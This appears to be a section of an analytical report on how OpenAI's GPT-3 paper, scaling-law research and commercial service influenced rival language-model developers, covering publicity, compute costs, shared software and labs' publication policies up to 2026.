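According to Google Trends, weekly search interest in "GPT-3" stayed at 1–2% of its peak from the paper's publication on 28 May 2020 until about 11 July. It then rose to 36%, and peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July.

Shevlane found the same pattern on Twitter. He downloaded about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July that mentioned GPT-3. The rate rose from almost nothing to about 900 tweets every three hours around 20 July, not counting retweets. He doesn't rely heavily on these numbers, because Twitter didn't reveal whether it had given him every relevant tweet.

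The most popular tweets came from early users of OpenAI's online service who showed GPT-3 writing working software. OpenAI had opened the service on 11 June, so users had been experimenting with it for a month before public interest took off. Readers of the paper would have found it hard to foresee what these users discovered. Branwen thought the standard benchmarks largely missed how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, and urged people to read samples of its writing instead.

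But search interest is a poor guide to when rival laboratories took notice. Very few people decide whether a company trains a large language model, and their searches would hardly show up in worldwide figures. Researchers in the field follow new papers, and the GPT-3 paper had been announced on Twitter.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the most important factor that helped similar models spread, but he is very uncertain whether it changed any leading developer's plans. His six-month estimate for Google and DeepMind doesn't separate the effect of the publicity from that of the paper or of inside knowledge.

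In 2020, GPT-3 made up a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country. South Korea ranked second, with about a third of China's share, and the United States ranked 17th, with about a ninth. China and South Korea also produced the first rival models of GPT-3's size, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA. This pattern is suggestive but unreliable, because few people in China use Google, and Shevlane warns that those who do may not be typical.

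### A dull paper and a public product

OpenAI's researchers had tried to avoid this kind of attention. They delayed the paper and made it deliberately dull, partly because they worried about speeding up AI. They gave little prominence to examples of GPT-3's writing, which would have been the easiest way for readers to see how good the model was.

Other people at OpenAI were meanwhile working on a product that needed publicity. Cameron, the OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed, said the online service began around January 2020 as an internal research tool. Colleagues discovered more about the company's large models as they tried them, and staff soon realized that the tool might be good enough to sell. OpenAI also had an incentive to show its investor Microsoft that it could earn money.

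People who think OpenAI sped up the race disagree about which release was to blame. Connor Leahy blamed the papers, while others point to the commercial service. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in late 2020 to start Anthropic. Shevlane says many onlookers inferred that the researchers objected to OpenAI's commercial incentives, and usually cited the GPT-3 service as an example. The researchers hadn't publicly criticized OpenAI when he was writing.

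OpenAI limited its delay in publishing because staff feared that somebody else would publish first. They couldn't have known how much time they had, because outsiders can't tell a laboratory with a secret model from one with no model. Rivals' secrecy can therefore lead a company to publish early even when none of them is close behind.

### What rivals took from each release

All three releases had some influence on rivals' projects. The Switch Transformer paper cited the scaling laws, and Naver and DeepMind borrowed details from the GPT-3 paper.

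OpenAI's online service gave rivals a business model. AI21 Labs in Israel and Cohere in Canada both trained models like GPT-3 and sold access to them, with rules for customers much like OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that in many places in AI21's terms of use, the company's name linked to OpenAI's charter, apparently by mistake. AI21 had clearly studied OpenAI's documents closely, but it might have built a model even without the service to imitate.

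OpenAI also gave other groups a reason to train their own models by keeping GPT-3's parameters private. Meta's researchers wrote that restricted access was holding back work on problems such as bias, and released OPT-175B to other researchers in response. BigScience, a research collaboration, made a similar argument for BLOOM, which it trained on a French supercomputer with €3 million of public funding. Both models came out about two years after GPT-3, so they gave more people access to large models without helping the leading developers advance.

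### What the published details were worth

The GPT-3 paper also gave the training settings OpenAI used, such as how much each training step changes the parameters. A developer without them has to find good settings by trial and error, usually on smaller models. Cottier estimates that publishing the settings saved 8% of the compute needed to copy GPT-3 (90% interval: 1% to 20%).

He got there in three steps:

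1. His own guess was that finding good settings takes 35% of a project's compute. A researcher who had trained large models at an AI company guessed 10%.
2. He gave the researcher's guess three times the weight of his own, which gives about 16% (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 35%).
3. He halved the result, because developers could have started from the published settings of other models.

The 8% figure is therefore based on two people's guesses and a rough correction. For a project like OPT-175B, which Cottier thinks cost about $6 million in compute altogether, the saving would be about $440,000. The compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, an 8% saving equals less than three weeks of growth, and even a 20% saving equals only about seven weeks.

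Cottier made similar estimates for other information that OpenAI published or could have published.

| Information | Developer | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's settings, which OpenAI published | EleutherAI | Saved two weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | EleutherAI | Would have saved two months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | Meta | Would have saved two weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
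| Large text collections and the code to prepare them, which EleutherAI lacked | EleutherAI | Cost four weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

These are also guesses, but the difference between EleutherAI and Meta makes sense. Meta had experienced engineers who could write much of the code themselves, while EleutherAI relied mostly on people working part-time. The laboratories closest to OpenAI would have gained the least from its code, because they already had their own.

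### Shared software and scarce chips

Developers got much of the software they needed from Nvidia and Microsoft. Jurassic-1, OPT-175B, BLOOM and EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model all used code from Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and all except OPT-175B appear to have also used Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Sid Black of EleutherAI found both tools frustrating and slow to adapt, but was glad to have them.

Cottier considers open training software the most important of the shared resources that helped others build models like GPT-3, ahead of the details in research papers, smaller models and datasets. OpenAI hadn't released or explained the software it used to train GPT-3. Nvidia's researchers had to work out for themselves how best to divide such a model among thousands of GPUs, and published their methods in 2021.

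Nvidia and Microsoft had released the first versions of these tools before the GPT-3 paper, so other developers would have had much of this help even if OpenAI had published nothing.

Software doesn't help much without chips, and Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by engineering skill. Each developer that succeeded needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for compute. He estimates that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries (90% interval: 64% to 98%).

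The histories of GPT-2 and GPT-3 support this ranking. Both times, OpenAI described its methods in a paper and at first withheld the largest model. Other groups released copies of GPT-2 within four to seven months. When Shevlane finished his thesis in early 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had released a copy of it. The main difference was that GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much compute, although its size also made the engineering harder. Leahy said that copying GPT-2 had meant plugging the parts together, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines.

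EleutherAI, for example, had the information but not the chips. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up on building a model of GPT-3's size, because Google's free computing program couldn't provide enough computing power. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, then offered to buy chips that EleutherAI could use in return for testing them. In April 2021 CoreWeave was still waiting for hundreds of GPUs because of the worldwide shortage.

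The published details removed one of the smaller obstacles for groups like EleutherAI. Google, DeepMind and Microsoft had much better access to chips and engineers, so OpenAI's publications could most easily affect whether they chose to use those resources to build larger models. Their researchers could see from the GPT-3 paper that scale worked, and their executives could see it from the demonstrations.

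### Secrecy since GPT-4

OpenAI stopped publishing most of its methods with GPT-4. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 gave the model's test scores but not its size, its training compute or how OpenAI had trained it. If published methods had been driving the race, training compute should have grown more slowly afterwards, because rivals had lost access to the leader's methods.

The largest known training runs show little sign that compute grew faster after GPT-4. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute grew about 65-fold, or roughly 4.5-fold a year. From GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimates, it grew about 25-fold in 28 months, or roughly fourfold a year. These estimates are rough. If one were off by a factor of three, the later rate could be as low as 2.5-fold or as high as just over sixfold a year.

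The comparison suggests that rivals didn't need OpenAI's latest training methods to keep increasing compute. They had the older papers, their own research and the knowledge that researchers brought with them when they changed jobs. But companies also had far more money for training after ChatGPT, which could have hidden any slowdown that secrecy caused.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of how much a training method helps. A developer without good methods may use more compute to reach the same result, as DeepMind did with Gopher before it worked out how to train Chinchilla. Secrecy could therefore make rivals' models worse without making their training runs smaller.

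The years since GPT-4 can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the first evidence for scale secret. By 2023 every large developer already knew that bigger training runs could produce much more useful models. OpenAI also continued to demonstrate the benefits by publishing GPT-4's scores and selling public access to the model. A proper test would need a period in which a company made a similar discovery and kept both the finding and the model secret.

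### Publication policies up to 2026

In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the top three language-model developers, which he named as Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more secretive on average. He expected them to protect their technical lead and commercial secrets, and to worry about misuse.

Up to then, Google had released the parameters of T5 in 2019 and Switch Transformer in 2021, but not those of PaLM or the chatbot model LaMDA in 2022. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason for withholding models, and that managers were worried about misuse. DeepMind, which merged with Google's main AI research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, had usually been more secretive. But both companies still described their models in detailed papers, including the Chinchilla paper.

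Even in its early years, OpenAI expected to publish less over time. Its 2018 charter says that it publishes most of its research, but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

OpenAI's more recent statements mainly concern access to its products and the reporting of risks. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promises to put AI in the hands of as many people as possible but does not mention publishing research. He calls the company's early worry about releasing GPT-2's parameters "misplaced" but says it led to OpenAI's policy of releasing successively more capable systems so that society can adapt to each one. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports state laws that emphasize public reporting of safety incidents and of tests for catastrophic risks. A company could report both without telling rivals how it trained a model.

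Anthropic has the clearest policy against publishing research that makes models more capable. In 2023, it said it generally didn't publish such work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, but its policy is only weak evidence that the 2020 papers sped up the race, since a company that sells AI models also has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret.

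Anthropic publishes much more about safety. With each new model, it releases a system card, a document that includes tests for dangerous abilities. In 2026 it also began publishing risk reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. It also reports on its plans. In a roadmap it was still updating in July 2026, Anthropic said it doubted that isolated computer networks, one of the security measures it was considering, would be feasible within one to two years.

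In its 2023 statement, Anthropic also said it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do, even when it wasn't publishing a paper. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint kept the abilities of such a chatbot from the public for well under a year.
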